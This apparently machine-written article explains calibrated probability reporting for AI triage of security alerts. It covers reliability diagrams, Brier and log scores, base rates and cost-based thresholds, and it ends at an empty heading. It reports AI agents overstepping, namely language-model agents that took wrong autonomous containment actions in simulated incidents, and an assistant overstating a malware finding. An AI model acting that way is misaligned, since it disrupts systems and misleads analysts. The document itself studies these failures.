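# Calibrated uncertainty reporting for AI assistants in security incident triage

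## How security alerts are triaged and where an AI assistant states its confidence

Calibrated uncertainty reporting means giving each judgment a confidence level that matches how often such judgments are right. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about one such day in five. In computer security, the judgments are about alerts, the records that a detection rule or model produces when it flags activity as suspicious. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but a few are the first sign of an intrusion. AI systems now do part of the sorting, and the confidence they state affects which alerts a person examines.

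A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. In *The Augmented Analyst*, Hubbard (2026) divides a SOC's work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to real threats. Triage is the initial decision to close an alert or escalate it for closer examination. Many SOCs organize their staff in tiers around this decision. Junior analysts in tier 1 triage alerts, and more experienced analysts in higher tiers handle those that tier 1 escalates.

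### One alert, from rule to closure

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage in a university's security operations center (SOC). Two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts during a fourteen-month field study, and the team built an AI assistant for the SOC's analysts.

One detection rule at that SOC fires when a computer opens an encrypted web connection to a hostname that follows the default pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel. The hostname is visible because the computer sends it unencrypted when it opens the connection. A Cloudflare tunnel makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Developers use these tunnels to show unfinished work to others, but intruders also use them to maintain access.

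The match produces an alert, which becomes a ticket, and a tier 1 analyst investigates it using four kinds of system. Threat-intelligence services show whether anyone has reported the outside address as malicious. The SOC's searchable log store shows which internal machine contacted that address around the time of the alert. A third system maps the machine's temporary network address to a hardware address and a name, and a registration portal links the device to a person. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values by hand between systems and waiting for results, and only a small fraction of the time making judgments.

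If the device belongs to a student, the analyst closes the ticket as benign and files a short report, because students on a university network run their own devices and a tunnel is not unusual. The AI assistant labeled fifteen alerts of this type uncertain, and analysts closed all fifteen as benign. The analysts knew how ordinary such tunnels were on their network, but the assistant had no tool that could provide this information. If the same tunnel had run from a payroll server, an analyst would have had good reason to escalate.

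After an alert is escalated, the work shifts from triage to deep investigation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ransomware attack in which the analyst must use network logs and memory dumps to reconstruct the intruder's scanning, the files that arrived and the methods of evasion. One finding leads to several further lines of inquiry. The paper's benchmark for language models separates the two tasks, with 135 alert-triage scenarios and 25 deep investigations.

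Analysts sometimes triage alerts in groups. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that links two alerts when they share a piece of evidence, such as a file or an IP address. The linked alerts form an incident, which analysts handle as one case. Most incidents hold only a few alerts, though some hold hundreds.

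### True, false and benign positives

When closing an alert, the analyst records what it turned out to be. Microsoft makes this step mandatory in Sentinel, its product for collecting and managing alerts, and offers five choices: true positive, benign positive, two forms of false positive, and undetermined. A true positive is an alert on real malicious activity. A false positive means the rule misfired because of faulty logic or faulty data. A benign positive means the rule fired correctly but on legitimate activity, such as the student's tunnel or a penetration test, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems.

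Benign positives complicate any probability that a system attaches to an alert, because the probability could refer to whether the rule worked or to whether somebody is attacking. The student's tunnel counts as a success in the first sense and a false alarm in the second. SOCs also define benign positives differently. Freitas and Gharib found that 81% of their classifier's errors confused benign positives with true or false positives, which they attribute mainly to the lack of a standard definition. Among the incidents that customers' analysts had graded, 46% were benign positives, 35% false positives and 19% true positives. The decision to close or escalate depends only on whether there is an attack, so benign and false positives can be grouped together for that purpose.

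The table below merges them in this way. It covers 9,160 incidents from one region and sets the classifier's verdicts against the analysts' grades.

| | Classifier: attack | Classifier: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysts: attack** | 929 | 220 | 1,149 |
| **Analysts: harmless** | 128 | 7,883 | 8,011 |
| **Total** | 1,057 | 8,103 | 9,160 |

Precision is the share of attack verdicts that were right, which was 88% (929 of 1,057). Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier caught, which was 81% (929 of 1,149). Accuracy is a poor substitute for either. The classifier was right on 96% of these incidents, but a program that marked every incident harmless would have been right on 87% and caught no attacks.

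The choice of denominator also matters. Freitas and Gharib say the classifier rarely mistakes attacks for harmless incidents, and give a rate of 2.4%. That rate is the 220 missed attacks as a share of all 9,160 incidents. As a share of the 1,149 attacks, it is 19%. A SOC manager deciding whether to let the classifier close incidents unread needs to know how many of the incidents it marked harmless were attacks, which is 220 of 8,103, or about one in 37.

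The counts use the analysts' grades as a proxy for the truth. The researchers also capped how many examples of each type of incident went into the data, so the 12.5% share of attacks in the table is not the share in a live queue.

### Why the two errors differ

If a SOC followed the classifier's verdicts, it would wrongly escalate 128 incidents and wrongly close 220. When an incident is wrongly escalated, a person spends time on it, notices the mistake and may well ask for a change to the rule. A wrongly closed incident leaves the queue, and nobody has a reason to reopen it unless a later alert, a victim or an outside party points back to it. Meanwhile, the intruder keeps access and can steal data or move to other machines.

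According to The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), live scans found that endpoint security software had already marked 51% of infected machines as mitigated. This is a share of infected machines, not of machines marked as mitigated, so it does not give the odds that any particular "mitigated" label is wrong.

Some evaluations build the asymmetry into the score. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security incidents, measures a detection rate D (the share of real attacks that the agent recognizes) and a rejection rate R (the share of benign alerts that it dismisses). It combines them in the form

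F = (1 + β²) · D · R / (β² · R + D)

where a larger β gives more weight to missed attacks. With β at 3, the benchmark puts experienced tier 2 analysts at about 0.86, on the basis of 85–90% detection and 70–80% rejection. The Microsoft table gives D = 0.81 and R = 0.98, hence a score of 0.82, somewhat below the analysts. With β at 1, which treats the two rates alike, the classifier would score 0.89 and the analysts 0.81. The cases behind the two sets of numbers are different, so this is no contest between machine and people, but it shows that the ranking can turn on how much worse one thinks a missed attack is.

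### Kinds of assistant

The Microsoft system is a *classifier*, a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels. It converts each incident to a row of numbers, built from 67 engineered features of its alerts along with details such as the organization and the detection rule. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the label, then classifies the row. The system processes new incidents every fifteen minutes. The method is old, takes little compute, and can handle millions of incidents.

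A *language-model agent* works more like the tier 1 analyst. The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built alternates between reasoning about what information it still needs and calling a tool to get it, until it can draft a report with an assessment, a recommendation and supporting evidence. All its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems.

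A *decision model* answers a fixed question, such as whether an alert is malicious, by giving a probability in one pass without writing any text. Vendors also call these System One models, and The Hacker News presents them as a low-cost form of triage. The analyst gets no reasoning to check, so they have to rely on the probability being well calibrated.

These categories overlap in products. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* (2026) describes language models used as classifiers, which read a detection and return a true-positive or false-positive verdict with a confidence score. The company has since trained a version that also reasons through the evidence.

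### Where confidence appears

The simplest place to state confidence is beside the verdict, as CrowdStrike does with its score. Confidence can also determine whether a verdict appears. Microsoft's system shows a triage label only when the label is expected to be right at least 90% of the time, which leaves 59% of incidents unlabeled. A missing label also indicates low confidence, but an analyst cannot tell whether the model's confidence was just below the threshold or far below it.

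Confidence is harder to recognize in a ranked queue of alerts. Wazuh's *alert triage*, the documentation of a security monitoring product, lists a verdict of escalate or suppress, a written rationale, and a risk score for prioritization that the company describes as a calibrated severity. Severity is different from probability, and a single score does not show which of them raised an alert's rank. An unlikely attack on a payroll server may deserve a higher rank than a near-certain nuisance on a test laptop. Rank also affects which alerts get reviewed, because a team that works from the top and runs out of time has in effect closed the alerts at the bottom.

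A written summary expresses confidence through its wording. In the university study, the assistant's drafts gave a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious, and analysts edited them before filing. In 26 of 108 tickets, they deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty. They may have had good reason, as with the student tunnels, but a later reader of the ticket sees only the firmer version.

Attribution, a judgment about who carried out an intrusion, is a further claim beyond the verdict and needs its own confidence level. Banstola and colleagues report a related error. A Windows machine had contacted a public service that tells visitors their own IP address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such services, and the alert cited one sample of it as background documentation. The assistant's draft named the malware and treated the sample as if it had been found on the machine, even while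 noting that no matching process had run there. Naming malware does not identify an intruder, but either kind of name reads as a finding in a report, even when the evidence is thin.

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure may not help an analyst decide whether to escalate an alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage (2026)* argues that tools often present confidence without connecting it to the unequal consequences of a false alarm and a missed attack. Each analyst who sees a figure of 30% must then work out alone whether that is high enough.

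### How much authority SOCs give these tools

An assistant may be authorized to advise, to close alerts, or to act, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network. Adoption surveys seldom distinguish these levels of authority. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 security practitioners, of whom 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Prophet Security, 2026), 40% of respondents have deployed AI and 56% are evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, November 2026) describes a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% had the technology in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Prophet Security and Dropzone AI both sell such products, and the surveys asked different questions, but in all three, roughly two SOCs in five had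 established use.

The term "autonomous investigation" probably suggests more autonomy than there is, since a system can gather all the evidence unaided and still leave the decision to an analyst. Practitioners' accounts suggest that this is the usual arrangement. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the SOUPS 2026 symposium on usable privacy and security, analyzed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums. Posters most often described language models as decision support during an investigation. Less often, a model made a first pass over incoming alerts and a person approved or rejected the result. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a fully autonomous system. In one, a security chief's system isolated machines and disabled suspicious accounts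 by itself.

Among posts that revealed whether the writer had adopted such tools, the share reporting active use rose from 27% between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% in the following eleven months. Much of that use was for modest tasks, with scripting and queries accounting for 28% of the adopted uses and reporting for 26%, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. Of the 58 opinions on reliability, 55 were negative.

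The posters were more relaxed about letting a model dismiss alerts. Eighteen posts praised language models for clearing false positives, and one team let a model handle noisy, low-impact alerts and pass only the outliers to a person. Mistakes are hardest to see when a model has the authority to close alerts, so a poster whose tool had wrongly closed an alert about a real attack might well have written the same satisfied post.

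Forum posts also can't show how common a practice is. Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job or employer, and their choice of forums and search terms may have missed relevant discussions. They also note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than other practitioners, so the posts may be an upper bound on awareness of these tools. Five posts about full autonomy can't be used to estimate a percentage of SOCs. The newest post was more than a year old by late 2026.

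## What a probability of attack means: calibration, ranking and base rates

Checking whether a system is calibrated requires a large number of alerts. A single alert either is an attack or isn't, and neither outcome shows whether a stated 20% probability of attack was right.

To define calibration formally, let p be the probability of attack that the system gives an alert, and let y be 1 if the alert is an attack and 0 if it is harmless. The system is calibrated if

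P(y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that it uses. The left side is the share of attacks among the alerts that received the value p. Calibration therefore belongs to a system and a stream of alerts together, and a system that is calibrated on one company's queue may be badly off on another's.

### The reliability diagram

The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe the standard construction in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. For probabilities of attack, an evaluator sorts the alerts into bins by stated probability, then plots each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its alerts that were attacks on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that attacks were more common in that bin than the stated probabilities implied.

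Here are ten invented alerts, four of them attacks:

| Stated probability | Alerts | Attacks | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 points too low |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points too low |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 23 points too high |

The diagram would have two points above the diagonal and one below it. Ten alerts are very weak evidence, however. Even if 10% were the correct probability for each of the first five, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them was an attack. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore draws a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated system's points would stray by chance.

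The choice of bins can also change how well calibrated the forecasts look. Putting the ten alerts above in a single bin would hide the miscalibration, because the average stated probability is 40% and four of the ten are attacks. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got drastically different diagrams. Their remedy is isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, and so determines the bins from the data.

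### Three scores for the same ten alerts

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the alerts:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of alerts in bin k, N is the total number of alerts, p̄ₖ is the bin's average stated probability and ȳₖ is its share of attacks. For the ten alerts, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.14. The *maximum* calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.23.

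ECE discards the direction of each gap. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence in the verdict the system favors. By that definition, the whole 0.14 is overconfidence, because the system was too sure that some alerts were harmless and that others were attacks. A SOC would want to separate these two errors, since being too sure an alert is harmless leads to missed attacks, while being too sure it is an attack wastes time.

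The Brier score takes its name from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The five alerts at 10% contribute 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85, the two at 40% contribute 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the three at 90% contribute 2 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.83. The total is 2.20 and the score 0.22, where lower is better. It splits into three parts:

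Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first part, reliability, is a squared version of the calibration gap, here 0.023. The second, resolution, measures how far the bins' attack rates differ from the overall rate ȳ, here 0.043. It is subtracted because separating alerts into riskier and safer groups should lower the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the share of attacks and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The sum is 0.023 − 0.043 + 0.240 = 0.220, as before. The split is exact here because all alerts in a bin have the same stated probability. When the probabilities vary within bins, the split is exact only for the score computed after replacing each probability with its bin's average, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains.

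The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily:

Log score = −(1/N) · Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The log score for the ten alerts is 0.67. If the system had given the attack in the first row 0.1% instead of 10%, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.22 to 0.24, because no alert can contribute more than 1 to the sum. The log score would have risen from 0.67 to 1.13. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the system gives a real attack a probability of zero.

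The Brier and log scores are both *proper*, meaning that a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. This makes them candidates for training rewards. ECE is not proper, as the first of the next two cases shows.

### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

Discrimination is the ability to score attacks above benign activity. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign alert, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

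Two more hypothetical systems score the same ten alerts. The first gives every alert a 40% probability of attack, which is the base rate. The second gives each of the four attacks 20% and each of the six harmless alerts 10%.

| | Original system | Always 40% | Attacks 20%, others 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| Log score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
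| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The system that always answers 40% is perfectly calibrated on these alerts, but it doesn't help with triage because it gives an analyst no reason to open one alert before another. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration error because a constant score can have a calibration error of zero.

The third system ranks perfectly, yet it has the worst Brier and log scores of the three. A SOC that escalated everything above 15% would catch every attack and raise no false alarms, but one that treated the numbers as actual probabilities and escalated only above 50% would miss every attack.

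Poor calibration is easier to repair than an inability to distinguish between alerts. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. If a vendor's scores rank alerts well but are poorly calibrated, a customer with enough records of past outcomes could correct them, for example by mapping the third system's 20% to nearly 100% and its 10% to nearly 0. No remapping can make the constant system distinguish one alert from another.

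### What rarity does to an alarm

AUROC does not change when attacks become rarer, because it always compares one attack with one harmless alert. The chance that an alarm is real does change, and in a live system attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what follows from this. The quantity of interest is P(I | A), the probability of an intrusion I given an alarm A. By Bayes' rule,

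P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(¬I) · P(A | ¬I)]

where P(A | I) is the detection rate, P(A | ¬I) is the false alarm rate and ¬I means no intrusion. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 0.00002.

If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000, an alarm is real 66% of the time. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the figure drops to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve, because it applies to the huge number of benign events. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change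 a lot, as long as intrusions stay rare.

At modern traffic volumes, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Kisielewicz and colleagues project the load for a web service that receives ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them attacks. Under one of their routing rules, a commercial decision model called Jev would raise 30,969 false alarms a day, or 0.3% of the benign requests.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears with attacks than with benign activity. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives an example from detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector's precision is 89% when 1 in 10 inputs is an injection, 43% when 1 in 100 is, and 7% when 1 in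 1,000 is. The likelihood ratio is about 75 in all three cases, so precision falls because the starting odds are lower, not because the detector is worse.

### Why 0.9 can mean 0.9%

Developers often train or calibrate on equal numbers of attacks and benign events, because a realistic mix would contain too few attacks to learn from. The resulting score is the probability of an attack if half of all events were attacks. The starting odds would then be one to one, so the odds implied by the score equal the likelihood ratio. For example, a score of 0.9 implies odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or a likelihood ratio of 9.

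Now move the model to a stream in which one event in a thousand is an attack. The starting odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or 0.9%. For any score s and base rate π,

p = π · s / [π · s + (1 − π)(1 − s)]

Kisielewicz and colleagues give the same conversion. The model's score would have to be about 0.9999 for an event in this stream to have a true 90% chance of being an attack.

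The correction also applies to low probabilities. Kisielewicz and colleagues count an attack as a confident miss when the system gives it a probability below 5% on the equal-numbers scale. At a base rate of one attack in a thousand, that corresponds to less than about one chance in 19,000, which is much stronger doubt than 5% suggests.

One way the conversion can go wrong is by using the wrong base rate. Detection rules remove most benign events before a triage assistant sees the alerts, so attacks should make up a far larger share of its queue than of the raw logs. An assistant that started from the raw-log rate would understate every probability.

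The formula also assumes that the kinds of benign events stay the same, which may not be true. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests one detector with the share of attacks held at 2%. When the benign cases are ordinary, 11.7% of its alarms are real, compared with only 3.9% when every benign case resembles an attack. A SOC whose developers run many Cloudflare tunnels could therefore find a vendor's probabilities too high even after correcting for the base rate.

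### How a low average hides confident misses

Because attacks are rare, a system that gives an alert a low score and calls it harmless will nearly always look right, even if it misses the real attacks. In Axelsson's example, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly while missing every attack.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 alerts, 50 are attacks. A system gives 40 alerts a 75% probability of being attacks, and 30 of them are, which is exactly right. It gives the other 9,960 a probability of 0.1%, and 20 of those are attacks, a true rate of 0.2%. The ECE and the maximum calibration error are both about 0.001, which looks excellent, even though the system rated 20 of the 50 attacks as almost certainly harmless.

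Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that if a system gives m real attacks a probability near zero, those attacks add at most m/N to the expected calibration error (ECE) of N alerts. Adding benign alerts shrinks that contribution toward zero, even though the system still misses the attacks just as confidently.

Biswas also reports that Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, had an ECE of 0.062 on a set of 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, and an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The first figure is uninformative because a detector that gave every input a probability of zero would have scored 0.072. The second measures how far the attacks' probabilities fall short of 1, so even a calibrated system scores above zero on it. A system that gave every input the base rate of 7% would have scored 0.93. Prompt-Guard-2 therefore gave the attacks low probabilities on average, but the second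 figure cannot by itself establish that it was miscalibrated.

The same paper also reports a related measure, the average of 1 − p over the attacks that a detector missed. Biswas calls this severity, although it doesn't measure damage. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three detectors in the main comparison. The thresholds explain much of this, because an attack counted as missed only if its score was below a cutoff of 0.028 or less, so the average could not have been below 0.97.

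If the system in the invented example had assigned 0.2% instead of 0.1% to the 9,960 alerts, it would have been perfectly calibrated with the same 20 attacks among them. Whether anyone could have done better depends on whether those attacks had something in common. Suppose all 20 came from 40 alerts about tunnels on servers. The true rate for those 40 alerts was 50%, but the system assigned them 0.1%, and thousands of harmless alerts hid this large error. If the 20 attacks instead looked exactly like the harmless alerts around them, the evidence was inadequate and adjusting the probabilities would not have found them.

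*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) addresses cases where the same stated confidence is too high for one type of input and too low for another. The standard check is to draw a separate reliability diagram for each known group. The paper's method searches for these types of input without predefined groups. A SOC can begin by grouping alerts in ways it already uses, such as by detection rule or machine type.

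Adjusting all of a model's probabilities together may not remove its confident misses. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a small decision model for system logs. Its developers fitted a single temperature, a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This removed almost all the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses, about 1,900 sessions.

Reporting calibration separately for real attacks and harmless alerts shows what probabilities the attacks received, which an average over all alerts hides. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) used this breakdown in medicine and found that calibration error was concentrated among patients who had the condition, the rarer class. Giving those patients more weight in training reduced their error but shifted it toward patients without the condition, which a pooled figure could easily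 miss.

Reporting results separately for each range of probabilities shows how many attacks are among the alerts that the system would close. For the invented system, the entry for probabilities below 1% would list 9,960 alerts and 20 attacks, which is 40% of all attacks. Counts are more useful here than the gap between predicted and actual attack rates, because a small gap can hide many missed attacks. If the predicted rate is 0.1% and the actual rate is 0.2%, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, but the closed alerts contain twice as many attacks as predicted.

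### Other things that confidence and calibration can mean

All the figures so far have been probabilities of attack, but many systems report the probability that their verdict is correct, which is how Guo and colleagues define confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* uses "confidence" to mean the probability of malicious activity. The two probabilities are equal when the verdict is malicious, but 90% confidence in a benign verdict means a 10% probability of attack. An analyst who sees "90%" in a column therefore has to know which probability it is.

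Verdict confidence can also be calibrated when the probability of attack it implies is not. Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts, all at 90% confidence. It calls 900 alerts benign and is right about 855 of them, and it calls 100 malicious and is right about 45. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the 1,000 verdicts are correct. But the alerts marked malicious are attacks 45% of the time, not 90%, and those marked benign are attacks 5% of the time, not 10%. Plotting the probability of attack would show both errors, whereas a diagram of verdict confidence would show only a single point on the diagonal.

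Severity is how much damage an attack would do if it were real. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) discusses systems that grade security findings from Info to Critical. In one of its examples, a model marks a database flaw as Critical although the test extracted no data. In another, a model marks a flaw as Low although it leaked an administrator's credentials. The paper proposes using calibrated probabilities to show how likely each grade is to be correct. However, a 60% chance that a finding deserves "Critical" is still an estimate about damage, not about whether anyone is attacking.

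Changing one fact at a time helps to separate probability from severity. If an alert's probability of attack rises when someone changes only the recorded value of the data on the machine, the estimate wrongly includes severity. The type of machine can legitimately affect the probability, however, because a tunnel on a payroll server is stronger evidence of an attack than one on a student's laptop.

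Some authors use "calibration" to mean restraint in acting. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four language models in charge of simulated incidents in which they could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 acted in all 40 episodes and took at least one wrong action in 90–97% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 85% of episodes and took a wrong action in 72%, which Barnes calls partial calibration. These "false positive rates" count episodes with at least one wrong action, so a rate of 90% does not mean that nine in ten actions were wrong. The average number of wrong actions was between 1.15 and 1.40 per episode.

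Barnes measured behavior and did not compare stated probabilities with outcomes. A model could give an accurate 10% probability that a machine is compromised and isolate it anyway, because it gives little weight to the harm of a needless shutdown. Another could wait for overwhelming evidence before acting and still state inaccurate probabilities. Restraint depends on the system's threshold for acting, which depends on the relative harm of needless shutdowns and missed attacks.

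## From probability to decision: costs, thresholds and handing over

Whether an analyst should open an alert depends on the probability of attack, the cost of a review, R, and the cost of a miss, M.

Closing an alert with probability of attack p has an expected cost of p × M. Examining it costs R, assuming for now that the analyst always reaches the right answer. Examining is cheaper when p × M is greater than R, so the rule is to examine an alert when

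p > R / M

Suppose a review costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $4,000. The threshold for review is then a 0.5% probability of attack. Of 1,000 alerts at that probability, about five would be attacks, so reviewing them all would cost $20,000, about the same as closing them all without review.

M is the damage that a review now would prevent, which is usually less than the damage of a full breach. If a breach costs $40,000 but later alerts would stop nine in ten intrusions before any harm, M is $4,000. M also varies by machine, so severity belongs in the threshold, not in the probability. If a miss costs $200 on a student's laptop and $10,000 on a payroll server, the thresholds are 10% and 0.2%, so a tunnel with a 2% probability of attack is worth reviewing on the server but not on the laptop.

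The rule also shows how much a given cut-off assumes a miss costs. A SOC that closes everything below 2% is acting as if a miss costs as much as 50 reviews, or $1,000 at $20 each. A manager who thinks a missed intrusion costs more than that should lower the cut-off. The common default of 50% implies that a miss costs only as much as two reviews.

### How existing systems set the threshold

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a slightly different threshold, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. This formula includes the cost of reviewing a harmless alert but not the cost of reviewing an attack. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 9.1%, compared with 10% for R / M. At a ratio of 50 to one, the two thresholds are almost identical.

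The paper tests the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labeled network traffic. With a cut-off of 50% on raw scores, a random forest missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. With a cut-off of 9.1% on calibrated scores, it missed 77 and raised 18,007. Calibration and cut-off changed together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The paper also proposes escalating any alert between 45% and 55% as a safeguard for uncertain cases, but those alerts are already above the 9.1% cut-off, so the safeguard never changes a decision. Fixed rules stood in for analysts in the test, and a study with 40 participants is planned but has not been run.

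Other designs leave the cost ratio vague or make it infinite. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage agent whose instructions state that the cost of a missed attack "substantially exceeds" that of an escalated benign event. That could mean five times as high, which gives a threshold of 20%, or 500 times, which gives 0.2%. *REFINE* (2026) maximizes accuracy while keeping recall at 100%, which makes the cost of a miss unlimited. Taken literally, this would allow an agent to close only alerts that cannot be attacks. In practice, a developer can check recall only on known attacks, and a system that catches all 100 known attacks in a test could still miss 3% of attacks in general.

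### The average below a cut-off and the alert at the cut-off

Of the incidents that Microsoft's classifier marked harmless, about one in 37 was an attack. If missing an attack costs more than about 37 times as much as reviewing an incident, reviewing all of these incidents costs less than closing them all unread. But those are rarely the only options, and the average is a poor guide to the risk in incidents nearest the cut-off.

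Suppose a system closes 9,900 alerts with a 0.1% probability of attack and 100 with a 5% probability. On average, 0.15% of the closed alerts are attacks, far below a 2% threshold. The 100 alerts at 5% should still go to an analyst. Reviewing them takes 100 reviews and catches about five attacks, which is worth 250 reviews if missing one attack is as bad as doing 50 reviews.

An average over all alarms above a cut-off misleads in the same way. If 80 alarms each have a 97% chance of being real and 20 each have a 62% chance, the overall precision is 90%. An analyst who reads "90% precision" as the chance that the weakest alarm is real will be much too confident in it.

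*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) relates the cut-off to the *false omission rate*, which in triage is the share of closed alerts that are attacks. If the scores are calibrated, this rate can't exceed the cut-off below which alerts are closed, and it is usually well below it. A team that accepts a rate of 15% can therefore often set the cut-off above 15%. In one of the paper's tests, the decision model Jev screened prompts for harmful content. With a cut-off of 15%, it let through 69% of the harmless prompts, and 3.3% of what it let through was harmful. With a higher cut-off, chosen to use more of the 15% allowance, it let through 97% of the harmless prompts, and 12.8% of what it let through was harmful. Such a cut-off limits the average risk, but individual alerts that are worth a review can still fall below it and be closed.

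### Closing, escalating or raising the alarm

Some systems can also raise an alarm or take action without waiting for a person. If F is the cost of acting on a harmless alert, such as isolating a machine that somebody needs, acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. This is cheaper than a review when

p > 1 − R / F

If a human review costs $20 (R), a missed incident $1,000 (M) and a needless action $400 (F), the system should close alerts with less than a 2% probability of being a real incident, raise the alarm above 95% and escalate everything in between. The middle band narrows as F falls.

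Machine-learning researchers study this kind of handover as *selective classification*, in which a model may decline to decide. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the model goes from deciding only its most confident cases to deciding all of them. Given 1,000 alerts, a system might be wrong on 1% of the 400 it is most confident about, 3% of the top 700 and 8% of them all. A SOC that accepts a 3% error rate would automate 700 alerts and hand the other 300 to analysts.

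The standard curve gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, so a system that closes every alert looks good when attacks are rare. A SOC would do better to plot missed attacks separately or weight each error by the harm it causes.

A system can also meet a limit on risk by rarely acting. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, considers a limit on the probability that a system acts and is wrong. That probability is the action rate multiplied by the error rate among actions, so a system that acts on 5% of alerts can be wrong every time and still meet a 5% limit. Li therefore also requires a minimum action rate. If the system must act on at least half of the alerts, a 5% limit means at most 10% of its actions are wrong.

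Li tested a method of this kind with six language models and three datasets, and the measured risk met its target in 90.3% of configurations. The models only had to choose which of four techniques was behind an alert already known to be an attack, so the results don't show how safely the method would close alerts.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

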